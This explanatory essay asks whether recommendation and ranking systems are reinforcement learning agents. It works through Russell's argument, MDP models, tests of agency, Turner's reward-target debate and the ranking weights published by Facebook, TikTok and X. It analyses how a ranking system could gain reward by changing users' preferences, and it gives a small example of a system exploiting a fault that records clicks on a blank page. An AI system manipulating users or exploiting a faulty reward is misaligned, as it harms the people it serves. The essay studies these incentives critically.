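# Can recommendation and ranking systems be analysed as reinforcement learning agents?

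## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A ranking system is software that chooses and orders items for a person. A search engine does this in response to a query, while a recommender system does it without one. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a recommender as an algorithm that picks which items from a large set a user will see, and gives the Facebook News Feed and the YouTube homepage as examples. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts on an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For more than twenty years some researchers have described recommenders in these terms, with the user as the environment. If this description is fully correct, it raises the concern that a recommender can collect more reward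 by changing the user.

The best-known statement of that consequence comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Designers of the algorithms that select content on social media typically have them maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell argues that such an algorithm can do this better by changing the user's preferences, so that the user becomes more predictable, than by learning what the user already likes. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. His list of consequences includes the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes a fuller version of the passage, in which Russell grants that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", so he does not mean his argument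 to depend on their being sophisticated.

An app can get more clicks from a reader whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose one reader clicks on half of the political stories and half of the sports stories he sees. The app gets a click half the time, whichever it shows him. Another reader clicks on nine in ten political stories and one in ten sports stories. She is no more interested in news overall, but an app with a record of her habits can show her politics and get a click nine times in ten. Making the first reader's habits like the second's would nearly double his clicks, but the whole gain would come from stories shown after the ones that changed his habits.

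zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell says, and doubts that present ones do. Making a person more predictable is hard. Noise would swamp whatever the algorithm gained by it, and so would the much easier gains from showing people what they already like to click. zdgroff also separates preferences from information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel through a recommendation will probably click on more of its videos, which is good for the algorithm, but that person may want exactly what they wanted before.

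A commenter called reallyeli, replying to zdgroff, offered a plainer explanation: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. The content may well make them more extreme, and they then click on more of it. This explanation doesn't require the algorithm to benefit from the change in the person. To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli asked whether training would still select a model that shows extreme content if that content did *not* make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because such content gets clicks in the short term anyway. This is the right question, but nobody in the thread had the data to answer it.

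### Older versions of the idea

The idea predates the big social media feeds. In *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005) objected that recommenders treated their task as prediction, when each recommendation is a decision with consequences. They proposed modelling recommendation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. Their model also uses a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In their example, an electronics shop can suggest a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, which the customer will buy with probability 0.6. A system that only predicts purchases would suggest the recorder, but people who buy the camera tend to come back for accessories, so the camera may earn the shop more in the end.

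Shani and colleagues built a recommender based on a Markov decision process (MDP) for Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop. The state was the last few books in the customer's cart, the action was a set of recommended books, and the reward was the shop's profit on a sale. In a live test, visitors received recommendations at random from either the MDP or a plain predictive model, and average profit per session was 28% higher in the MDP group. This difference could be due to chance, because when they randomly shuffled the profits among users, 8% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from looking ahead. In a simulation using their own learned model of customers, the optimal policy scored 118.5, just over 1% more than the 117.0 scored by a policy of recommending the most likely purchases. Besides looking ahead, the MDP accounted for profit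 and estimated how much a recommendation raised the chance of a sale, which the predictive model did not.

In the 2002 conference version of the work, Shani and colleagues could test only the predictive part. The MDP would have looked worse than the predictor on historical data, because it recommends items by their expected value to the site, while a test on historical data measures how well a system guesses what people were going to buy anyway, without a recommendation.

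The Mitos system did plan beyond the next sale, but it steered what people bought. Buyers of Roger Zelazny's science fiction often went on to buy books on Greek or Hindu mythology, and a recommender with this information can plan for those later sales without changing anyone's values. By 2018 a darker version of this picture had appeared in philosophy, which described a recommender as a software agent whose environment is the user's behaviour. On this view, the agent can raise its own utility by offering the user a fair trade, exploiting known biases, deceiving the user or restricting the user's options. This account treats lasting changes in what the user believes or wants as side effects, which can arise even when the system is rewarded only for immediate actions. Russell instead treats the change in the user as the algorithm's strategy.

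### How a ranking system works

Engineers build most large ranking systems as a series of stages. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists moderation first, which removes items that break the platform's rules. Retrieval, or candidate generation, then narrows a pool that can run to billions of items, using calculations fast enough for that scale. Ranking scores each remaining item on the value of showing it to this user in this context, often with a weighted sum of predicted responses such as clicks and comments. Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that five reports of the same football match do not fill the screen. A textbook chapter from Manning calls this last stage post-processing and adds another after it, delivering and recording.

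The recording matters most here because engineers retrain the prediction models on the log of what the system showed and what the user did. At Mitos, an administrator retrained them by hand every two or three weeks. The system's choices therefore shape the data its later models learn from, whatever the learning method. Every system of this kind has this feedback loop with its users, but the loop alone does not make it a reinforcement learning agent.

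### Policy, reward, return and discount factor

Suppose that a news app shows its reader one story per visit. The state is her situation when she opens the app. The system knows part of it, such as her past clicks and the time of day, while her mood and opinions stay hidden. The action is the story. The policy is the rule that maps what the system knows to the story it shows. The reward is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she does not. The return adds up the rewards from this visit and all later ones, with a discount:

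G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the present click counts, and the policy that maximises the return is myopic. At γ = 0.9, a click ten visits away counts for about a third as much as a click now. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, is a common rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter, and here it is ten visits.

Suppose the app can now show her one of two items. The first is a weather report, which she will click with probability 0.6 and which leaves her click rate on every later visit at 0.6. The second is the opening story of a long political scandal. She will click on it with probability only 0.5, but we assume that seeing the headline is enough to make her follow the affair, which raises her click rate on every later visit to 0.7. A myopic policy shows the weather report. At γ = 0.9, the expected return is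 6.0 for the weather report and 6.8 for the scandal, so a far-sighted policy shows the scandal. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.5.

She may click more later because she learned of a story she was always going to enjoy, or because her politics hardened. A reward that counts clicks is calculated the same way whatever the reason, so it does not reflect zdgroff's distinction between information and preference, even though that distinction is real.

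The example also quantifies zdgroff's doubt. The easier gain is the tenth of a click that the app gives up on the first visit. To make up for that loss, the scandal has to raise her click rate on all later visits by a little over one percentage point at γ = 0.9, but by only a tenth of a point at γ = 0.99. An ordinary experiment would need nearly four million visits in each of two groups to detect a rise of a tenth of a point. A far-sighted system can therefore have a lot to gain from a small lasting change in users but no practical way of finding it. The largest platforms have that much traffic, so noise is a stronger objection for a bookshop than for them.

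### What each learning method assumes

Supervised learning fits a model to past examples and uses it to predict the outcome in new cases. Here, each example records whether a particular reader clicked on a particular story, and the app shows a reader the story the model predicts she is most likely to click. The method takes its examples as given and has no term for how showing a story affects the reader.

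A contextual bandit learns by choosing which story to show. It receives a reward only for the story it chose, so it must sometimes explore by trying stories whose reward is uncertain. But it assumes that its choice doesn't affect the situation at the next visit. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a version in which the reward is a noisy linear function of a fixed list of numbers representing the user's preferences. Real preferences change in response to what people see, so the bandit alters the environment it learns from, but its model doesn't account for this. Any effect on users is therefore an unintended consequence of the algorithm.

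Reinforcement learning in the full sense drops the assumption. Actions change the state, and the value of the later state counts. Shani and colleagues use the standard equation for the best value obtainable from a state s:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a. The sum adds up the values of the states s′ that the action might lead to, each weighted by its probability. If γ is 0, the sum drops out, leaving only the immediate reward, which is what a bandit maximises. Some writers count bandits as a kind of reinforcement learning, which is defensible but hides the one difference that Russell's argument depends on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) describes recommenders as using conventional machine learning, bandits and, increasingly, general reinforcement learning.

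### Three claims

When someone asserts that a feed is a reinforcement learning agent, they may mean any of the following:

- The description claim: one can write the system down as a policy that acts on a user and receives rewards.
- The training claim: engineers in fact train the system with a reinforcement learning algorithm.
- The incentive claim: the optimisation covers the later effects of the system's choices on users, so that changing users can pay.

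The description claim is easy to satisfy. It holds for a feed that ranks stories by a supervised prediction of clicks, although the training claim is false there. It even holds for an untrained feed that puts the newest story first, because "newest first" is a policy and an analyst can treat clicks as rewards.

The training claim can hold without the incentive claim. The simplest case is a reinforcement learning algorithm that engineers run with γ = 0. A less clear case came up in the forum thread, where Flodorner pointed out to zdgroff that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. The training claim therefore holds for that experiment. Flodorner thought that whether the system had an incentive to change preferences depended on whether the features in its state were causally connected to those preferences, and it was unclear whether a myopic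 bandit could have done the same job.

An incentive can also exist without reinforcement learning. Shani and colleagues rejected methods that learn after every recommendation because they would slow the site down. Instead, they estimated the transition probabilities from logs and calculated a policy from those. Many people would now call this model-based reinforcement learning, so the example is arguable. A clearer example is a company that trains only click predictors but tests several versions and keeps whichever has the most users left after three months. This selection takes longer-term effects into account even though each version is myopic. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) caution in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

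Russell's argument depends on the system having an incentive to change its users, but his premise that it maximises click-through does not establish one. Click-through, as he defines it, concerns the items now on the screen, and a system that maximised it one screen at a time would gain nothing from making users more predictable later. Computing's *Social media*, reporting on his BBC Reith Lectures, describes a different objective, which is to keep the user interacting with the platform for as long as possible. The argument is stronger with that objective, because how long a person stays depends on how the system's earlier choices affected them. Which objective a given platform pursues is an empirical question. Users may also change under a system that has no incentive to change them, as in reallyeli's loop, or stay the same under a system that has one.

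To judge a particular system, an analyst describes it as a decision process and identifies the reward. The analyst then finds how far ahead the optimisation reaches, both in the training method and in any slower process of retraining, A/B tests (experiments that give randomly chosen users a different version) or automatic tuning. Next, the analyst tests whether the system has an incentive to change the user, and separately measures what happens to real people. The same steps apply to search rankings, job recommenders and generated content.

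## Describing a ranking system as an agent acting on a user

To describe a feed as a Markov decision process, an analyst has to specify the state, action, transition, reward and episode. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) gives the usual mapping. As in the news app, the action is what the system recommends and the reward is how the user responds. The state is the current user and their history on the system, and the transition is the effect of the recommendation on that state. This mapping leaves the analyst several choices that affect what the analysis can find.

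### Filling in the parts

The state consists of the history, which is stored on the company's servers, and the user's preferences, which are in her head. The history changes every time the feed shows something, but her preferences may not. If a model's state includes only the history, it will have a transition after every action, so a transition in that model is not evidence that the user's preferences have changed.

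Dean and Morgenstern write down one way in which preferences might move. A list of numbers, p, represents the user's tastes and another, q, represents an item, both with length 1. The user's affinity for the item is the product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After the user sees the item, her new preferences are

p′ ∝ p + η(p·q)q

where η sets the size of the step and ∝ means that the result is scaled back to length 1. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If a feed keeps showing one item that the user likes even slightly, her preferences converge on it. With η = 0.1, a user who starts with an affinity of only 0.1 reaches 0.9 after 32 showings. Getting high ratings is therefore almost trivial in this model, since the system only has to find something the user mildly likes and repeat it. This isn't a finding about real people, who also get bored, as Dean and Morgenstern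 acknowledge. But it does show how much depends on the transition. If preferences were fixed, repeating a barely liked item would be a terrible policy.

The process is partially observable because the system never observes p. At best it observes the user's affinity for the items it has already shown, usually with noise. Two readers with the same click history can have different preferences and respond differently to the next story. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple model of boredom with such a hidden state. At each step, a viewer's attention span halves and then rises by the quality of the video just shown. Watch time is the video's quality multiplied by the attention span. If one viewer has been shown many videos of quality 1 and another many of quality 0.5, their attention spans settle at 2 and 1. When both are then shown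 a video of quality 1, the first watches for twice as long. A system that recorded only the current video and its watch time would wrongly attribute the difference to taste.

The standard remedy is to let the policy depend on the whole history, or on an estimate of the hidden state calculated from that history. The Mitos bookshop did a simple version of this by using the last few books in the cart. This remedy is limited because a recommendation that reveals something about a user's preference may also change it.

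The action can be one story or a whole list. There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose and order ten stories out of a thousand, far too many to try. An analyst can instead treat each story as a separate action, which is how the ranking stage scores them. This keeps the model manageable but ignores the effects stories have on each other, such as when a reader skips one because of the story above it.

An episode is the stretch of interaction over which rewards are added up to give the return. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) treats each session as an episode. The user's intention stays fixed during a session, but the same user may want something else that evening. If the episode ends with the session, the return excludes any effect the feed has on the user's tastes by the following week, so maximising the return gives the system no reason to change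 those tastes. If the episode instead covers the user's whole time as a customer, that effect counts towards the return.

### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The agent could be the ranking model, the whole pipeline or the company. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how drawing the boundary too tightly can hide an incentive. Its example is actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method in which the critic predicts the reward for each possible action and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy, so an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its environment. An analyst who treats the actor and critic together as one agent will see the incentive.

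A feed has the same two parts, a model that predicts clicks and a rule that sorts stories by those predictions. It is therefore wrong to say that the feed "only predicts clicks", since that describes the model alone. However, the example has only one step, so it shows influence on the immediate outcome but not on what the user will want later.

A wider boundary around the agent includes more of the causes of what people see. The ranking model can't show a story that retrieval has already dropped, so explaining why a story is missing requires looking at the whole pipeline. A boundary around the company also includes the people who choose the objective and use A/B tests to pick between versions. The company is an agent by any definition, but we learn little about the software by calling it one.

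The environment can be one user or the whole population. In a population model, the state is the mix of users, so average clicks per user can rise because people who disliked the feed have left, even if those who stayed have not changed. Conversely, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites an earlier model in which recommendations influence each person's opinion but the distribution of opinions across the population can stay the same, in which case a survey of average opinion would not detect the influence.

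The population also includes the people who make content. They respond to what the feed promotes, and their new work changes what the feed can show. Dean and colleagues point out that most simulators used to train reinforcement learning recommenders treat the supply of content as fixed.

### A description that always fits

Whichever of these choices the analyst makes, a ranking system can be described as an agent, because any input-output rule counts as a policy. Requiring the policy to be optimal doesn't rule out any feeds, since the analyst can choose the reward after seeing the behaviour. The newest-first feed, for instance, is optimal for a reward of 1 whenever the newest story is on top. Because the description fits every possible feed, it can't be used to predict what a particular feed will do, and a useful test of agency has to be one that some feeds would fail.

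### Two stricter tests

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, accept that one can describe any physical system either as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which responds mechanically to its inputs. They ask which description explains the behaviour better. Each starts with a probability of one half. The device hypothesis spreads its probability over many input-output rules. The agent hypothesis spreads its probability over many goals and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for its goal, with some errors. Bayes' rule then gives

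P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities of the observed behaviour under the agent and device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was over 900 times as probable as the device description. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, it counted as a device. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested the method only in small grids like this.

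Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent. Under their counterfactual test, a system is an agent if it would have had a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails because it would be the same in a wider pipe. A thermostat alone also fails, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. For the same reason, they count the training process of a typical reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces.

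Their formal version also requires that the adaptation disappear when the system's outputs no longer affect anything. This excludes systems that merely track the world. For example, a bestseller list that a newspaper compiles from bookshop sales changes when readers' tastes change, but it would change in the same way if nobody ever saw it.

Suppose a news app shows everyone the same ten stories, which an editor picked last month because they had the most clicks. The list fails the counterfactual test because it would stay the same if readers began to avoid whatever the app put on top. The editor and the list together would pass if the editor would have picked other stories for such readers. The method of Orseau and colleagues also favours the device description. "Show these ten stories" explains everything the list does, while a goal of getting clicks would not explain why a football fan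 and an opera fan see the same page. The case is harder if the app has no information about its readers. Showing popular stories is then its best way to get clicks, so the device and agent descriptions do about equally well, as Orseau and colleagues say they do for a thermostat.

If a company retrains a ranker every night on the day's clicks, the ranker and its retraining together pass the counterfactual test, because different responses from readers would change the data and so the next day's ranking. The ranker alone does not pass during the day, when its parameters are fixed. Orseau and colleagues would probably count even the daytime ranker as an agent, judging by what they say about AlphaGo. One of AlphaGo's networks only reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of that network would be an enormous list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few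 words to state. A large ranker is similar, but working out which actions serve a goal requires a model of the environment, and a reader is much harder to model than a grid.

Passing the counterfactual test can establish the incentive claim only if the analyst varies the later effects of a choice and leaves the immediate click unchanged. In the earlier example, the app could show a reader either a weather report or a political scandal. If the scandal headline no longer raised her later click rate, a far-sighted system with γ = 0.9 would switch to the weather report, whose expected return of 6.0 would now exceed the scandal's 5.9. A myopic system would show the weather report in both cases.

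Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a recommender that maximises clicks as predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. An earlier analysis, using causal influence diagrams (graphs of decisions, variables and rewards), had found that this design gave the recommender no incentive to change those opinions. They reply that the incentive depends on where the user model came from. If the company learned it from past clicks, a change in how content affects people's opinions would change the click data, then the retrained model and then the recommendations. They interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. That seems too strong for a myopic ranker, because its recommendations would shift in much the same way if television had changed people's opinions, just as a bestseller list would.

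### Whether the reward is the system's goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained on a reward does not necessarily have that reward as its goal. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, such as the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. Turner doubts that trained policies will generally be like this. In his account, reward changes the network during training by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action, and the finished policy need not represent reward at all.

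Suppose a fault in the news app records a click every time the app shows a blank page. A reward optimizer that could infer this would show the blank page constantly. A ranker whose training data never included the page would have no particular tendency to show it. But once the page entered the data, retraining would push it up the ranking, regardless of what goal, if any, the ranker had.

Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards rewarded actions without learning a model of the environment. But the pseudonymous writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post about their disagreement, is a request for proofs or experiments that would show how broad the range is. Systems that plan are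 the clearest examples for gwern's side. The Mitos bookshop, for example, calculated its policy by explicitly maximising expected profit.

Turner's argument also doesn't fit an ordinary feed that ranks by predicted clicks very well, even if its engineers used no reinforcement learning. Every time the feed runs, it calculates an expected reward for each story and puts the highest first. The argument fits best where engineers train a policy directly on rewards and then freeze it.

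Few feeds run the same model for long. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that training and acting are separate in a system with a training cut-off but happen together in one that learns continually, as people do. A ranker that is retrained nightly falls between the two. Whatever one night's version represents internally, retraining keeps pushing later versions towards what the reward counts. The incentive claim is about this retraining process, so it can hold for a feed even if no version of it has clicks as a goal.

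### Users who steer the feed

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the state and the action. Users who understand the feed break this assumption. For example, a user may skip a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want a week of similar ones. She is responding to the policy she expects, so if the company changes the policy, her clicks change too, and probabilities estimated from the old logs no longer hold. The interaction is then a game, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

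Shirali models a user with inconsistent preferences. The user's rational "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1" determines how long the engagement lasts. For example, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting and hold the listener's attention for longer. The platform maximises listening time, so it does better by playing the singer. The listener can commit to skipping the singer's songs often enough that calm music becomes the platform's better choice. This is a Stackelberg game in which the user commits to a strategy first and the platform responds.

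Skipping costs her some enjoyment now, so it pays only if she looks far enough ahead. Let the calm music be worth r_b to her and the singer r_a. When other users' behaviour pulls the algorithm strongly towards the singer, her effective horizon must exceed

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

interactions. With values of 10 and 8 the threshold is five interactions, and with values of 10 and 9 it is ten. A user with a shorter horizon gives in and plays the singer every time. It helps if the platform adds a button that takes a little effort to press and signals that she isn't interested. If the singer holds her for twice as long as the calm music does, and pressing the button costs her 1, the threshold of five falls to 3.5. These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has full knowledge of their strategies, which is generous to both.

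Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study users who withhold clicks to protect their own opinions. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After a click, it becomes a weighted average of the user's original opinion, her current one and the content. Without a click, it drifts back towards the original. For example, a user starts firmly against a bill, at −1, on a platform that always recommends articles in favour of it, at +1. The weights are 0.3 on her original opinion, 0.3 on her current one and 0.4 on the article. If she clicks on everything, she ends up at about 0.14, mildly in favour of the bill. If she clicks less and less until she stops, she returns to −1. If she cuts back only when her opinion has moved further than she will tolerate, it stays within that limit in the long run.

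Mollabagher and Naghizadeh partly build the return to −1 into their model by assuming that influences outside the platform pull people back. In their mathematical results, the platform also recommends the same content forever, so these results show what a user can do against a feed that doesn't learn. In a click log, her restraint looks the same as a lack of interest, which is a difficulty for a feed that does learn.

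There is some evidence that real users behave strategically. Shirali cites empirical work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite large surveys. But Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, doubt that a single user can do much to "teach" an algorithm, because a platform typically uses the same one for a large population. The users in their model understand the algorithm's current policy and respond to it as well as they can, but don't try to change it.

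Users who adjust to an algorithm's advice can make the decision process unstable. In one model, the algorithm is a reinforcement learning program that gives advice, as when a rental platform suggests prices to hosts. When the algorithm gains from choices higher than those that suit the user, its learning never settles. It exaggerates, users allow for the exaggeration, and it adjusts again. In simulations, both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory, but the algorithm had no stable policy for an analyst to describe.

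The two accounts of what a user can achieve are compatible because they concern different parts of the system. A user's clicks can quickly change a personalised feed's inferences about her, and Shirali's users exploit this. Her clicks hardly change the rule that turns those inferences into recommendations, because the company trains it on everyone's data. An analyst can therefore treat that rule as fixed when one person steers her own feed, but not when millions of people adopt the same habit, such as skipping anything that looks like clickbait.

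## Identifying the reward

When people talk about what a feed "optimises", they may mean any of four numbers. If the news app has a model that predicts clicks, the first is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. A common loss for a story with predicted click probability p is −ln p if the reader clicks and −ln(1 − p) if she doesn't. The second number is the ranking score, which the app uses to sort stories and which is usually a weighted sum of predicted responses. The third is the launch metric, such as the minutes per day that people spend in the app, which the company checks before it replaces one version of the app with another. The fourth is the company's revenue, which for most feeds comes from advertisers.

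These numbers do not always change together. Raising the weight on comments affects what readers see but does not change the click model's loss. A new version that favours long articles may increase reading time but lose money, because readers scroll past fewer adverts. A reward is whatever number a given optimisation is meant to raise, so the analyst has to specify the optimisation. The reward is the ranking score when the app picks the next story, and the launch metric when the company picks between versions.

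### Accuracy and clicks favour different readers

The loss and the ranking score are the easiest to confuse, since the score is calculated from the model's predictions. But each improves with different changes in the reader. Suppose she now clicks on half of the stories the app shows her. Over the next month she might get bored and click on only a tenth, or get hooked and click on seven tenths. If the model's predictions match her click rate as it changes, its average loss per story is 0.69 now, and would be 0.33 if she got bored or 0.61 if she got hooked. A system scored on accuracy would therefore do best if she got bored, while one scored on clicks would do best if she got hooked. A reader who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable, so Russell's argument that predictable users are good for clicks only holds if users are predictable in what they *will* click on.

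Ordinary training can't reward a model for boring its readers, because it uses a log of past clicks that the model's predictions can no longer affect. A model would be rewarded for changing its readers only if models were selected for their accuracy on data that their own recommendations had produced. For example, a team might run two models on live traffic and keep the one that better predicted its own readers' clicks. A model that bored its readers would then have an advantage, because their clicks would be easier to predict.

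Descriptions written for the public often blur the difference between prediction accuracy and predicted engagement. In Fast Company Middle East, researchers who studied X's feed write that platforms predict engagement and then use "the accuracy of those predictions" to tailor what comes next. Taken literally, this describes a system scored on accuracy, but X sorts posts by the engagement its model predicts, whether or not the prediction is right.

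### The ranking score as a formula

For a user u and an item x, the usual ranking score is

score(u, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(aᵢ | u, x)

where each aᵢ is something the user might do, such as liking or replying, P is the model's estimate of how likely she is to do it, and wᵢ is a weight that the company chooses. If the reward is wᵢ each time the user takes action aᵢ, then the score is the expected immediate reward, written R(s, a) in the equation for the best value of a state. The formula has no term for the value of later states.

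The best-known example is Facebook's News Feed, which the company rebuilt in 2018 around "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how close the two users were. The *Washington Post* later reported that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020.

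A TikTok document that the *New York Times* obtained in 2021 gave a simplified formula of the same kind:

score = P_like · V_like + P_comment · V_comment + E_playtime · V_playtime + P_play · V_play

Each V is the value TikTok attached to a response, and E_playtime is the expected viewing time. The *Times* published the formula without the values. The document also named retention and time spent as goals, so TikTok's ranking score was separate from the company-level metrics it was supposed to improve.

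Twitter published the weights its algorithm gives to user actions in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, reports a reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Twitter then replaced the weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile. If Allen read the first version correctly, the update halved the weight of a reply relative to a retweet. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, describes the new weight of a reply as 27 likes.

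Take two posts. The model predicts that a user will like a holiday photo with probability 10% and reply to it with probability 0.5%. For a provocative opinion, it predicts 2% for each. With the updated 2023 weights, and counting only these two actions, the scores are

- photo: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1175
- opinion: 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.28

The opinion scores much higher than the photo, although the user is two and a half times as likely to respond to the photo in some way. The opinion would score higher under any weights that made a reply worth more than about 5.3 likes.

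### What X disclosed in 2026

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system. X says the system uses a transformer, a type of neural network, based on its Grok language model to predict how likely the user is to engage with each post. Social Media Today reported that the model works from the last 128 posts the user engaged with. The final score is a weighted combination of the predictions, but X did not publish the weights. In a May update, X (2026) added a small pre-trained version of the model and listed fifteen predicted actions. It said that actions such as liking have positive weights and that blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones, but still gave no numbers. An analyst could therefore establish the form of the reward but not whether a reply was worth more than 5.3 likes, which would decide whether the photo or the opinion ranked higher.

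X released the weights on 13 August (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). They have since changed, and by December the like weight had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, according to one user's reading of the repository (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). In the table below, the 2023 weight for a report comes from a separate source (helloai, *X just open sourced its algorithm*), and a dash means that these sources give no value.

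| Predicted action | 2023, updated | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to a mutual follow's original post | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 | −234 |

The weight for reports multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Antipov adds that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for an average post, reports subtract less than half as much as likes add.

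Part of a large weight only makes up for the action being rare, so the weight doesn't show that X values the action highly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the August code, finds this explanation in the code itself. The weights are better evidence of which changes in a user would raise the score. Under the August weights, a rise of one percentage point in a user's chance of replying adds 0.05 to the score of each post, while the same rise in her chance of liking adds 0.005. If the system has an incentive to change its users, it therefore gains ten times as much from making them more likely to reply as from making them more likely to like a post by the same amount. The weights don't show how hard either change would be to produce.

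Negative weights can reverse this ranking. Under the August weights, the opinion scores 0.11 and the photo 0.075, but an extra one in 1,200 chance that the user will press "not interested" is enough to erase that lead. If a user argues with posts she hates but never presses the button, her behaviour gives the system very misleading evidence of her preferences.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of posts unchanged. Mick describes the move from −43.2 to −55.72 as a larger penalty for "not interested". That is true relative to the weights for a report or a copied link, but the like weight rose faster, so one "not interested" offset 86 likes in August and about 79 in December.

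### What the sum leaves out

X adjusts each post's score, a weighted sum, before it fills the feed. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, to 62.5% of the original for the second post and 43.75% for the third, with a floor of 25%. Another step moves similar posts apart. An analyst who treats the weighted sum alone as the reward will therefore get it slightly wrong, and very wrong for some posts.

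X's bonus for mutual follows, for example, raises the reply weight on an author's original posts from 5 to 20 when the user and the author follow each other. Suppose the holiday photo comes from such a friend and the opinion comes from a stranger. Without the bonus, the photo scores 0.075 and the opinion scores 0.0825 after the discount for strangers. With the bonus, the photo scores 0.15 and ranks above the opinion. X added the bonus to address a fault in its reward. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He called the change a "15x boost" and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the bonus adds 15 to the weight, which quadruples it. Nobody outside X has confirmed the effect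 on ragebait.

Mick also found labels in X's code for posts that fish for replies, along with X's explanation that the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with these labels. He couldn't confirm that X had turned this on, because one switch isn't public. If X has, predicted replies count for some posts and not others, so no single table of weights can describe the reward.

The August weights already included reading time, at 0.004 for each second the model expects the user to spend on a post. If the prediction enters the sum in plain seconds, an expected 30 seconds of reading adds 0.12 to the score, more than the opinion's likes and replies together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the real contribution depends on how X normalises its predictions.

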